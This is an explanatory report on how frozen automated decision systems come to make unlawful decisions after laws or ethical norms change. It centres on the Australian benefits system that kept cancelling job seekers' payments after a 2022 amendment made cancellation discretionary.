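# AI systems that decide by outdated law and ethics

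## What is frozen when an AI system is put to use, and why is it left that way?

Public agencies, hospitals, courts and lenders use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Such a system keeps applying the logic its makers gave it until someone changes it. Meanwhile, the law, professional standards and moral opinion change. A system that made correct decisions in its first year can therefore make unlawful ones in its fifth, even when every component works as its makers intended.

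Until April 2022, for example, Australian law was that officials "must" reduce or cancel a job seeker's benefit if the person persistently missed appointments or other compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances. Nobody changed the computer system, which went on cancelling the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that these cancellations were unlawful.

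The benefits computer was a frozen system, meaning a deployed system whose decision logic stays the same until someone changes it. A norm is a law, professional standard or moral view by which a decision counts as right or wrong. Norm change is a change in what counts as the right decision. The Australian amendment is a clear example, because the same missed appointment by the same person called for a different decision in May 2022 than in March.

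### Where a system keeps a norm

In the benefits computer, the norm was written as a coded rule: if an official records a failure without a reasonable excuse, cancel the payment. Programmers who build a system this way write the legal rule into it explicitly, if imperfectly, as the legal researcher McBride points out in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*. An auditor can then compare the coded rule with the statute. In this case, the auditor would have had to notice that the program lacked a step that the law required after April 2022, between recording the failure and cancelling the payment.

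A fitted formula keeps its norms in numbers. A statistician collects past cases, chooses which characteristics to count, and calculates how heavily each must weigh for the total to match the past outcomes as closely as possible. In its simplest form the result is

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … , with approval if score ≥ t

where each x is a fact about the person, each b is a coefficient (the weight of that fact) and t is a threshold. The choice of the x's already involves a norm, because the law may forbid counting a certain fact at all. If the formula does count it, the coefficient fixes how much it helps or hurts. The threshold is the most openly normative part, since past data can show a lender how many borrowers default at each score but cannot settle how many defaults are acceptable.

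Trained models have far more of these adjustable numbers, usually called weights, and nobody chooses them one by one. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Usually, each past example has a training label, which is the answer the model should learn to give (such as "grant" or "refuse"), and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. If the labels are past human decisions, the model also learns the norms applied in them. An official who refused an application in 2016 applied the rules of 2016, and the file may record the refusal without the provision behind it. McBride quotes the legal scholar Suksi's point that the new decision starts from the pool of old decisions, even though those may have started from a provision of law. After training, an engineer cannot normally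 identify the weight that holds the 2016 provision.

Language models, which generate text from patterns learned in very large collections of writing, also have a training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered the training data. That data may well include a statute, its earlier versions and years of commentary on all of them. McBride observes that training data have no hierarchy, so nothing in them gives the version in force priority over the one it replaced. Some providers and deployers add retrieval, which gives the model current documents when it answers, so the documents can change while the model's weights stay frozen.

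The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a narrower term, "locked", for an algorithm that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020) quotes this definition. A language model that words its answer differently on each run does not meet the first condition, but it is still frozen because its weights, and whatever they encode about the law, do not change. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026) also argues that the division into locked and adaptive software is a poor fit for systems that draw on outside sources.

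Several of the best-documented cases of outdated automated decisions involve no machine learning. The Australian system ran on coded rules, and the kidney-function formulas that counted a patient's race were fitted equations short enough to work out on a calculator. Under the AI Act, whether a system counts as AI depends on whether it "infers" how to generate its outputs, so a program that only executes hand-written instructions probably does not qualify.

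These cases are still relevant to learned models, because the basic problem does not depend on the technique. The system's logic stays the same when the norm changes, so someone with the authority and access to change the system has to notice. A programmer can then insert a missing step into a coded rule, and a statistician can drop a term from an equation and refit it. To repair a trained model, engineers must work out which labels reflect the old norm, correct or discard them, retrain the model, and test whether the old pattern is gone. The errors probably differ too. An outdated coded rule goes wrong in the same way every time it applies, while a trained model may reach the currently correct answer in some cases and the outdated one in similar ones. The rule and formula cases are therefore good evidence that organisations miss norm changes, and of how they miss them, but not of how often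 a learned model will decide by the old norm.

### One loan application, three dates

A decision by a frozen system has three dates. The build date is when someone last set the system's logic. The decision date is when the system decided the case, and the review date is when someone later judges that decision.

Suppose that in March 2021 a lender fits a scoring formula to the repayment records of loans it made between 2014 and 2019. The formula adds points for income and repayment history and subtracts 15 for any gap in employment longer than six months. The lender approves applicants who score 60 or more. In January 2023 the legislature bans lenders from counting parental leave against an applicant. In September 2024 a woman who spent eight months on parental leave applies for a loan. She has 68 points before deductions, so her final score is 53, and the lender refuses the loan. She complains,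 and in May 2027 a regulator examines the refusal.

The refusal was correct under the law of March 2021, when the system was built, but unlawful under the law of September 2024, when the decision was made, because she would have passed without the deduction. The law may have changed again by the time a regulator reviews the decision, perhaps to protect anyone who stopped work to care for a relative, and the regulator would then have three sets of rules to choose from.

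The build date can also mislead. If the lender lowers its threshold to 58 in 2022, the system's logic has a new build date, but the 15-point deduction is no newer. If the lender had instead trained a model on its loan officers' past approvals rather than on repayments, the labels would reflect the lending standards of 2014 to 2019, and the system could be out of date on the day it went into use.

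The same lender's formula could also age in two other ways that are easy to confuse with norm change. The facts behind it can go stale. For example, it treats a certain income as comfortable because that income was comfortable in 2019, but prices have risen since. The people it assesses can also change, for instance if the lender starts advertising to self-employed drivers, who hardly appear in the old records. In both cases, the lender still wants to know whether the applicant can repay, and no one has changed their mind about what a right decision is. In the parental leave case, the legislature changed what counts as a right decision.

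Machine-learning engineers usually use "data drift" to mean a change in the inputs a model receives. "Concept drift" is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. McBride lists both among the problems that affect learned systems. A change in norms would count as concept drift by that definition, but so would a rise in interest rates that made the same income a weaker sign that a borrower will repay. The term therefore doesn't distinguish changes in norms from other changes.

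Newer data can correct for stale facts or an unfamiliar population, but they correct for a changed norm only if the people who produced the new labels had already adopted it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, gives the example of a personnel department that periodically retrains its screening model on the latest twelve months of job applications. If the recruiters spent those months applying a superseded standard, the retrained model learns the old norm from newer examples. Facts and norms sometimes change together, as when doctors revise a treatment standard because a trial has produced new evidence.

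### Why operators leave the logic alone

Sometimes an organisation leaves a system unchanged simply because it doesn't see that anything needs changing. The Australian employment department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had not envisaged any changes to "practice or processes" when the law was amended. But organisations also freeze systems deliberately, sometimes for good reasons.

The reasons for leaving parts of a system frozen depend on who controls them. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A public agency that commissions a system for its own use can be both.

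Providers in regulated fields leave a system unchanged mainly because testing and approval apply to a particular version. An algorithm that kept learning after approval could drift from the version the FDA reviewed, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) explains, and the evidence of safety would no longer describe the product in use. Manufacturers must generally submit a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 machine learning-enabled devices the FDA authorized in 2024 and found a median of 162 days between submission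 and clearance, with a range from 23 to 887. Only 28 of the devices came with a plan for later changes that the FDA had approved in advance. The median covers submissions of every kind, so a modest update may go faster.

Approval of a fixed version is only as good as the standard reviewers checked it against. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (2021) argues that locked algorithms are not inherently safer than adaptive ones and can do more harm if their training data are out of date. A manufacturer may then need new approval to bring the algorithm in line with current medical knowledge.

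European law will create a similar incentive, including for deployers. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk uses or alters its intended purpose. Article 43, in its original wording, requires a new assessment after such a change, and under Article 25 a deployer that makes the change itself takes on the provider's obligations. It is often unclear which changes are substantial. CERRE, whose paper had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of an employer that uses the vendor's settings menu to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off in its recruitment software. This may change the risks even though nobody has touched the code or the training data. An employer would therefore have some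 reason to hesitate before correcting an outdated criterion this way.

None of this explains why European organisations have left systems alone so far, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026, amended Article 43 and postponed them. They will apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

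Cost is a more ordinary reason to leave a system unchanged, with or without a regulator. McBride acknowledges that retraining can be expensive, but warns that an operator who skips it is more likely to end up "freezing the future and scaling the past". Updating one system can also make another work worse. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital in which one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and passes the score to others, including one that sets the alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system updates it on more recent patients and makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward system may now work worse, although nobody has altered it, because a "high-risk" score no longer means what it did when the ward system was tested.

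That hospital is a thought experiment, but the Australian benefits system is a real example. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed it in 2025 and found that the software had become increasingly unstable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the review confirmed harm to job seekers, some of it caused by the unanticipated effects of successive changes. Staff therefore have reason to be wary of changing an old system, even where leaving it alone is unlawful.

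A deployer may also be unable to make the change. Software contracts commonly let the customer use a system and adjust certain settings while the vendor keeps the code. Article 25 protects intellectual property and confidential information even where it requires suppliers to help with compliance. The employer in CERRE's example can move a cut-off because the vendor built a menu for it, but if the outdated norm is in the model's weights, the employer has to ask the vendor to change it. The vendor can also change the system without any decision by the employer, as in another of CERRE's variants, where it replaces the underlying model with a newer version. It is hard to establish how often contract terms have blocked a needed correction, because the contracts are seldom public.

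The last reason is the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Under a rule that stays the same, two people with the same circumstances who apply a year apart get the same answer, and both can know it in advance. Some courts have tried software to achieve this consistency. McBride describes a three-month trial by appeal judges in Douai and Rennes of a program intended to reduce variation between rulings, and a system in Shanghai that can alert a judge when a draft criminal judgment departs from earlier similar cases. Such an alert may catch an arbitrary decision while the law stays the same, but after the law changes it may go off when a judge applies the new law correctly. The norm itself determines which cases count as alike. Before April 2022, two Australian job seekers who had each reached the final penalty without a reasonable excuse were alike for the purpose of cancellation.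 Afterwards the rest of their circumstances had to be alike too, but the computer process had no step at which anyone checked them.

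## How does a system that worked correctly come to make wrong decisions?

The Australian benefits computer went wrong because the amended law required a step that the software did not have. A change in law or ethics can turn a system's correct outputs into wrong ones in at least four other ways, even though the system still does what its makers built it to do.

### Five routes to a wrong decision

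The simplest case is a rule that stays in the code after the law has changed. Suppose a housing office pays a rent allowance to households earning less than 20,000 a year, and a programmer types that limit into the program. Two years later the legislature raises the limit to 22,000, effective 1 July, but the program doesn't update automatically and nobody at the office edits the number. From 1 July the program wrongly refuses every household that earns between 20,000 and 22,000. The households report their incomes correctly and the program compares them accurately, but it still uses the old limit.

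Editing a number in the program does not help if the new law adds a step. Suppose the legislature instead tells the office to consider hardship before refusing anyone. Officials now have discretion, the legal power to choose among outcomes after weighing a person's circumstances. But the application form has no question about hardship, the database has no field for it, and the program refuses people based on income alone. Two households with identical records may now deserve different decisions, so no calculation on those records can get both right.

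A legislature or a profession can also forbid the use of a fact that the system counts, as doctors did when they took race out of the kidney-function formulas. Once the ban on counting parental leave takes effect, a decision by the lender that subtracts points for it may be unlawful even if the deduction doesn't change the outcome. An applicant who has 40 points before the deduction and needs 60 would be refused either way, but the lender has still counted her leave against her. Deleting the input may not end its influence, because a learned model can get much the same information from a related fact, such as a break in pension contributions.

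An old norm is harder to notice when a system learns it from training labels taken from past decisions. *AI, Hume and a guillotine*, by de Abreu Duarte, describes an imaginary model for selecting doctoral students. It learns from past admissions that good candidates have high grades, come from top universities and are white. The model predicts whom earlier committees would have chosen, but this prediction cannot establish whether anyone ought to choose that way.

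Amazon scrapped a recruiting program that had learned, from data about who had succeeded at the company, to penalise women, as Crootof recounts in *Cyborg Justice* (2019). Sex discrimination in hiring was already unlawful in the United States, so the data is better evidence that people ignored a norm than that the norm later changed. Training reproduces violations of a norm in the same way that it reproduces outdated norms.

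Adding new decisions to the training data does not cancel the old ones. When a higher court overrules a precedent, that one judgment changes the answer in every similar case that follows. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) quotes the researcher Binns as saying that in machine learning, "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". Suppose the training data for one type of applicant contains 9,900 refusals from before a reform and 100 grants from after it, with no date or other fact to tell them apart. A model that fits this data well will estimate the chance of a grant at about 1%, although every such applicant is now entitled to one.

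Finally, some systems predict an outcome, and a reform can change how often that outcome occurs. Recidivism scores, which estimate whether someone will offend again, are exposed to this. Imagine a court that detains defendants whose estimated chance of missing a hearing is at least 30%. When engineers fitted the formula, 20% of defendants missed hearings. A new law then makes courts send reminders, and the figure falls to 10%. If the defendants who miss hearings still differ from the others in the same ways as before, Bayes' rule for revising probabilities gives the correction:

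new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

Suppose the formula puts a defendant at 40%, or odds of 2:3. The overall odds have fallen from 1:4 to 1:9, so her odds are now 8:27, or a chance of about 23%. The court should release her, but the formula still returns 40%. The standard for detention has stayed the same, and the reform has changed the facts to which the court applies it. Newer records would therefore help, but they arrive only after the reform. As the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2020) points out in *Code-Driven Law*, nobody can train an algorithm on future data.

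### How accuracy under the old norm becomes error under the new one

Let x be the recorded facts of a case, N₀(x) the right decision under the old norm, N₁(x) the right decision under the new one, and m(x) the system's output. P(...) is the share of cases in which the statement in parentheses is true, so P(m ≠ N₀) is the system's error rate under the old norm.

Consider a case in which the norm change has altered the right answer. If the system still gives the old answer, it is wrong under the new norm. It can be right under the new norm only if it was wrong under the old one. Every changed case is therefore an error under at least one of the two norms, and the share of changed cases cannot exceed the two error rates added together:

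P(N₀ ≠ N₁) ≤ P(m ≠ N₁) + P(m ≠ N₀)

Moving one term across gives a minimum for the new error rate:

P(m ≠ N₁) ≥ P(N₀ ≠ N₁) − P(m ≠ N₀)

If a reform changes the right answer in 20% of cases, a system that followed the old law perfectly now gets those cases wrong. A system with a 5% error rate under the old law now gets at least 15% of all cases wrong.

For small reforms this minimum is useless. If a reform changes only 1.5% of answers and the old error rate was 5%, the right-hand side is negative, and any error rate satisfies the inequality. The changed cases alone are more informative. For a yes-or-no decision, the system's accuracy on those cases under the new norm is exactly one minus its accuracy on them under the old norm. The more accurately it applied the old norm to them, the more of them it now gets wrong. A system that used to decide 95% of them correctly now decides 95% wrongly,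 while a less accurate system that used to get 80% right now gets 80% wrong.

The calculation assumes that x contains every fact the new norm makes relevant, which is false when the law adds a step such as weighing hardship. It also counts only wrong outcomes, so it omits refusals that were unlawful because the lender considered a forbidden fact, but that the lender would have made anyway.

In a hypothetical example, a system decides 10,000 cases with 95% accuracy, so it makes 500 mistakes. A new law then reverses the right answer in 150 of the cases it decided correctly, and changes nothing else. If the system decides the same 10,000 cases as before, it now makes 650 mistakes, and its accuracy falls to 93.5%.

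| Group of cases | Correct under the old law | Correct under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,350 (93.5%) |
| The 150 that the law changed | 150 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| The other 9,850 | 9,350 (94.9%) | 9,350 (94.9%) |

Overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points, but all 150 people get the wrong decision. An engineer who tests the system against labels from before the reform will still measure 95% accuracy, because those labels reflect the old law.

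### Why monitoring, complaints and spot checks can miss the change

A team monitors accuracy by comparing outputs with known right answers, so fresh cases help only if the people who label them apply the new law. Even then, the team could miss a real drop in accuracy. If it checks 400 random cases a month and true accuracy is 95%, chance alone will commonly move the monthly result by up to two points either way, so the team could mistake a fall to 93.5% for normal variation. Alarms for data drift do not go off, because the applicants in this example have not changed. A lender that tracks repayments never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and even that would not show whether the refusals were lawful.

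Complaints depend on people knowing that the law has changed, realising that the change covers them, and thinking it worth the effort to object. If 2% of people with a wrong decision complain, and the reform adds 150 wrong decisions, complaints rise from ten to thirteen. Staff may check the three extra complaints against the same program or the same outdated manual. If the new law is stricter, the 150 people receive something they no longer have a right to, and few of them will complain.

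Spot checks can also miss the problem because it affects so few files. A reviewer who pulls 50 of the 10,000 files at random has about a 47% chance of drawing none of the 150 affected files. Even if the reviewer draws one, it will pass if the reviewer checks only whether the program followed its specification. Ten files picked from the affected group would expose the problem, but the reviewer would first have to know how the law had changed.

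Researchers who test legal language models can similarly overlook change over time. The main benchmarks split court decisions at random into training and test sets, as Ovcharov (2026) notes in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, so a model is trained and tested on the same mixture of old and new cases. Ovcharov instead separated 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions by period and trained four models to predict from the facts whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. Models trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013 scored 11 to 27 points lower on decisions from 2022 to 2026 than on those from their own period. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the three outcomes.

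Outdated training does not explain that whole range, because models trained on the wartime decisions also had trouble with them. A fairer comparison uses the same test cases. On decisions from 2022 to 2026, models trained on pre-war decisions scored 13 to 18 points lower than the same models trained on recent ones. Even this gap reflects changes in the disputes and in how judges write, as well as changes in the law. The models were also fairly weak, and a simpler method that counts words outscored all of them on decisions from the period it was trained on. But that method lost about 28 points over the same interval in Ovcharov's earlier work, so the decline is not limited to weak models. Invasion, martial law and judicial reform produced a drop that anyone who separated the periods would see, whereas an amendment like the one in the invented example would barely change the scores.

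### Freezing the future and scaling the past

Hildebrandt uses "code-driven law" to mean legal norms or policies written in computer code, and she argues that such law freezes the future and scales the past. McBride borrows her wording to warn operators who skip retraining.

Her argument starts from how written law adapts. Statutes and contracts contain terms with no exact boundary, such as "reasonableness". When circumstances change, the parties can argue for a different reading, and an independent court can adopt it without changing the text. A program cannot apply such a term until someone has decided exactly which cases it covers, and it then applies that reading to everyone. Programming therefore combines making, interpreting and applying the rule in a single act, whereas constitutions divide these tasks among legislature, courts and administration.

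In Hildebrandt's view this freezes the future because the program cannot adapt to circumstances its makers did not foresee. They can add branches for new situations, but she expects these always to lag behind events. It scales the past because the program is limited to past decisions and applies them to every new case. She doubts that machine learning solves the problem. Even if a model keeps learning from new data, someone must still decide in advance what the program will do at each level of the model's output.

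A court can change what a provision means without changing its wording, so an agency that watches only for new legislation will miss some norm changes. People can give a text a new meaning by arguing over a single case, while a program keeps its old meaning until someone rewrites it. Programmers rewrite code all the time, though, so "freezes" is too strong if it means that code cannot change.

One reply is that people are no better. Aidid and Alarie, whose book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) is the main work Markou criticizes, describe existing law as uncertain, expensive and inconsistent, and cite studies of misclassification in US federal courts. They want computation to give everyone an immediate answer to almost any legal question, and report that their own models predict outcomes in one area of US tax law with over 90% accuracy. Markou objects that such a figure measures agreement with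 past cases. It cannot show that a model would break with precedent when a new situation requires it. The 95% figure in the invented example has the same weakness.

Still, human officials do apply old rules. In September 2024 the British government mistakenly released 37 prisoners whom courts had convicted of breaching restraining orders. Prosecutors had charged them under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 instead of the Sentencing Act 2020, as Croft and Davis (2024) reported. A new early-release scheme excluded this offence, but prisoners convicted under the older Act were not labelled as ineligible, according to The Independent's *37 offenders prosecuted using old harassment law freed in error*. The Victims' Commissioner blamed incorrect logging in the system's records. Prosecutors and courts made the original mistake, which led to the wrong releases because a later process relied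 on their records.

Human errors of this kind tend to be less uniform. Crootof points out that judges keep encountering new information and experiences, and that retirements and career changes keep bringing in new judges. Some officials will read the circular about a new law in its first week, and others will still be using the old rule a year later. Similar applicants then get different answers, which is unfair but gives somebody a reason to ask why. An outdated program applies the old rule to all of them, so comparing two cases reveals no discrepancy.

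An official who knows the new law can also ignore an outdated manual. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, warn against exaggerating how new control by code is, but they too distinguish rules that people can disobey from technology that removes the choice. Their examples concern the people a rule addresses, such as golfers whose carts cannot leave a set path, but the distinction also matters for officials. If the program itself issues a refusal, an official who knows that the refusal is unlawful may have no way to stop it.

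The stronger reply is that a programmer can correct code for every case at once, while an agency has to retrain its officials one by one. Crootof accepts that code has a reputation for flexibility but doubts that organisations will use that flexibility. Habit, bureaucratic inertia and lobbying can make a program as hard to change as a statute, and the public is less likely to notice a rule inside a program than one in a published law. For learned systems, she wants enforced requirements for frequent updates and dedicated funding for them. Another legal scholar, Volokh, has proposed replacing AI judges every three years. Crootof is predicting how courts that combine human judges with AI would behave, and does not measure how long real corrections take.

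Whether an outdated program makes more wrong decisions than officials who are slow to learn a new rule depends on how long the program goes uncorrected. Suppose a reform changes the right answer in 1,000 cases a month, and every official starts out applying the old rule. If they learn the new one at a steady pace over two years, they make about 12,000 wrong decisions. A program that someone corrects after six months makes 6,000, and one that nobody corrects for 18 months makes 18,000. With these invented figures, the program makes fewer wrong decisions than the officials only if someone corrects it within a year.

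## What happens when benefits law changes but the computer system does not?

The Australian benefits computer kept applying the old law for almost 27 months. Parliament's amendment took effect on 8 April 2022, and the government stopped the payment cancellations on 4 July 2024. In between, 964 people lost their payments through 985 decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government agencies, considers those decisions unlawful and published two reports on the case in 2025. The reports show how two agencies changed a law together without noticing that their software no longer complied with it.

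### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework is Australia's system of penalties for job seekers on income support who miss compulsory tasks, such as agreeing to a job plan, applying for a minimum number of jobs or attending appointments. It began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Contracted firms called employment services providers set most people's tasks and record the ones they miss. All of them use a large, mostly automated computer system.

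Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks are suitable, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone found unable to meet the requirements at either point goes back to the Green Zone. Anyone Services Australia finds capable enters the Penalty Zone and must go three months without a failure to get out.

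In the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia officer investigates each new failure and decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. The third leads to cancellation, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. In 2025 the usual full rate of JobSeeker Payment started at $715 a fortnight (in Australian dollars), so a cancellation cost someone on that rate about $1,430. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites an estimated poverty line of $978 a fortnight for a single adult.

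### Section 42AF(2) before and after April 2022

The penalties for persistent failures come from section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. It applies when a person has persistently failed to meet the requirements and has no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Before April 2022, the section provided that the Secretary of DEWR "must" reduce or cancel the payment in such cases. Services Australia officers made the decision on the Secretary's behalf. The headings around the section in the 2019 version also refer to compliance action that "must be taken" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019).

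The 2022 amendment kept both conditions but replaced "must" with "may", which gave officers discretion. The government's explanatory memorandum, the document that accompanies a bill through Parliament, said this flexibility was for cases where the penalty would "have no practical effect" or was otherwise inappropriate. For example, a job seeker might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

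After the amendment, the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded the failure. This had worked under the old law, because officers had nothing left to decide once they had rejected an excuse. The amendment gave them a further decision to make, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that they did not weigh the person's circumstances themselves.

Automation alone did not make the cancellations unlawful. Section 6A of the same Act lets the Secretary use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. The Ombudsman's guidance says the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies to get outside legal advice before automating one. The cancellations did not raise that question, because neither a person nor a program had weighed the circumstances. The finding of unlawfulness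 is the Ombudsman's formal opinion, not a court judgment, but DEWR accepted all the resulting recommendations.

### Who lost their payments

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, only 16% of the people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The computer cancelled the payment of everyone who reached the last step, so the overrepresentation must have arisen earlier, from who missed tasks, who got demerits from providers, and whose excuses officers accepted. But the missing step was the last point at which an officer could have considered someone's circumstances.

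Some outlets have given the total as 9,642, which is 964 run together with a footnote number from the first report. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported 1,009. That matches the 964 plus another 45 people whose payments the system cancelled under a different section of the Act after the July 2024 pause.

The total of 985 decisions also leaves out some decisions affected by the amendment, because it covers only cancellations for persistent failures. The 2022 Act made the one-week and two-week reductions discretionary too, but DEWR did not pause those until 6 March 2025, eight months after it had paused cancellations under the same subsection. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* also invites claims from people who lost their payments for refusing or leaving a job. The department accepts that officers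 may have made those decisions without "appropriate discretion" from the same date, 8 April 2022. The Ombudsman's totals include neither the reductions nor the cancellations for refusing or leaving a job.

### How two agencies missed the change

Services Australia already reinstated a job seeker's payment at once if they gave a good excuse shortly after a cancellation, and the department thought the amendment would bring the law into line with that practice. But the bill that Parliament passed gave officers much broader discretion. The explanatory memorandum still repeated the department's view that nothing would change in practice, so an official could read it and conclude that the software did not need changing.

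At DEWR, the policy team gave instructions for the amendment and the legal team drafted it. The policy team told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked. The legal team had thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". As a result, neither team saw how the wording would affect the automated process. The Ombudsman faulted the policy team for not briefing the lawyers fully, and the lawyers for not asking how such a broad discretion would fit the existing process.

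Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. On 23 April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. It added that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts, and that they could look again if any emerged. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the matter, and no record of how it had reached its conclusion. The bill went to Parliament on 27 May. The bill was large and both agencies were working quickly, which helps explain why the question about "must" got so little attention.

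After the law took effect, the agencies' checks could still have caught the mistake. DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, the written specification of what the program should do. The Ombudsman could not establish that these tests compared the program with the statute. Services Australia's quality checks covered whether legislation supported a decision, but the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The cancellations were also too rare for spot checks to catch many of them. They averaged about 37 a month in a program that had roughly 700,000 job seekers in 2025.

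Similar checks did find ordinary programming errors. In February 2024, routine testing showed that the system was keeping people in the Penalty Zone after a demerit had come off their record, which affected 73 job seekers. In May 2024, staff comparing the business rules with the software found that it had been moving some people into the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete. That error had existed since 2018 and affected 88 people. DEWR released a fix for each within about two months, although an error it found in 2020 had taken more than two years to fix. The problem with section 42AF(2) was different because the program was still working as its designers had intended after the law had changed.

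Deloitte's review, from December 2024 to June 2025, compared the system with DEWR's policy and business rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that Deloitte found the program's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent, and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. DEWR acknowledged that it had also failed to translate the law properly into software in 2018. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from the original design rather than the amendment.

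The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, which might have helped by setting binding rules on fairness, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. DEWR worked on a draft during 2022 and 2023. After a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier automated debt-recovery scheme, DEWR put the draft aside because it wanted the rules to fit whatever the government adopted for all its agencies. The Ombudsman responded that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

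It is less clear that issuing the draft rules would have prevented the cancellations. The draft called for reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes, and the Ombudsman thought properly developed safeguards could have reduced the risk. But DEWR regarded the draft as putting its existing protections into law, and those protections had not caught the problem. To prevent the cancellations, the rules would have had to require someone to compare the program with the current Act.

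### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the amendment took effect, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, and the lawyers finalised their advice in September. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the whole period, about 350 came after the first warning.

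There is some case for waiting, since in September 2023 DEWR had only been told of a risk, and stopping a penalty that Parliament had provided for is a serious step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have acted then, but considered that it knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. Wrongly pausing the penalty would also have done less harm than wrongly continuing it. A pause of a few months would have let some people keep money they might otherwise have lost, while the unlawful penalty took four weeks' income from people already below the poverty line. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

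DEWR made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations. It briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, and the next day it wrote in a note published with its quarterly statistics that cancellations might have been "applied incorrectly". As late as February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR did not begin contacting those affected until 5 June 2025, when some of them would have had to remember their circumstances from three years earlier.

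### Compensation for a decision that nobody made

No officer had considered these people's circumstances at the time, so DEWR had to work out afterwards what an officer would have decided. It used a government scheme for losses caused by defective administration because, it says, limits on arrears left no practical remedy under social security law. Its staff reviewed each cancellation and recommended compensation only if they concluded that the person would have kept the payment if an officer had exercised the discretion lawfully.

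The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that by 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each, which is roughly what a four-week cancellation cost. DEWR had recommended payments totalling slightly more than $936,000. Another 54 people whom it had initially turned down had sent more information for a second review.

DEWR reasoned that the scheme pays for actual loss, which has to be assessed person by person, and that someone whose payment an officer would have cancelled anyway would have gone without the money in either case. The Ombudsman judged this approach unfair because, even if a lawful decision might have had the same result, the agencies had cut off these people's income unlawfully, which immediately affected whether they could afford basic necessities.

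The department's approach also needs good evidence of each person's circumstances, which the files often lacked. When the Ombudsman's staff observed Services Australia interviews, the background information from providers seemed minimal and generic. The biggest influence on the outcome was how well and how willingly job seekers explained their problems to an officer they had never met. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's decisions that someone was incapable of meeting the requirements rested on newly disclosed information. A reviewer working from old files would often not have had that information.

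The Ombudsman also objected to how DEWR dealt with the people it had wronged. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or the reasons for it, which made it hard to know what evidence to send. The letter approving compensation did not include the amount. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to ask about all losses, including stress and trauma, before it decided how much to pay.

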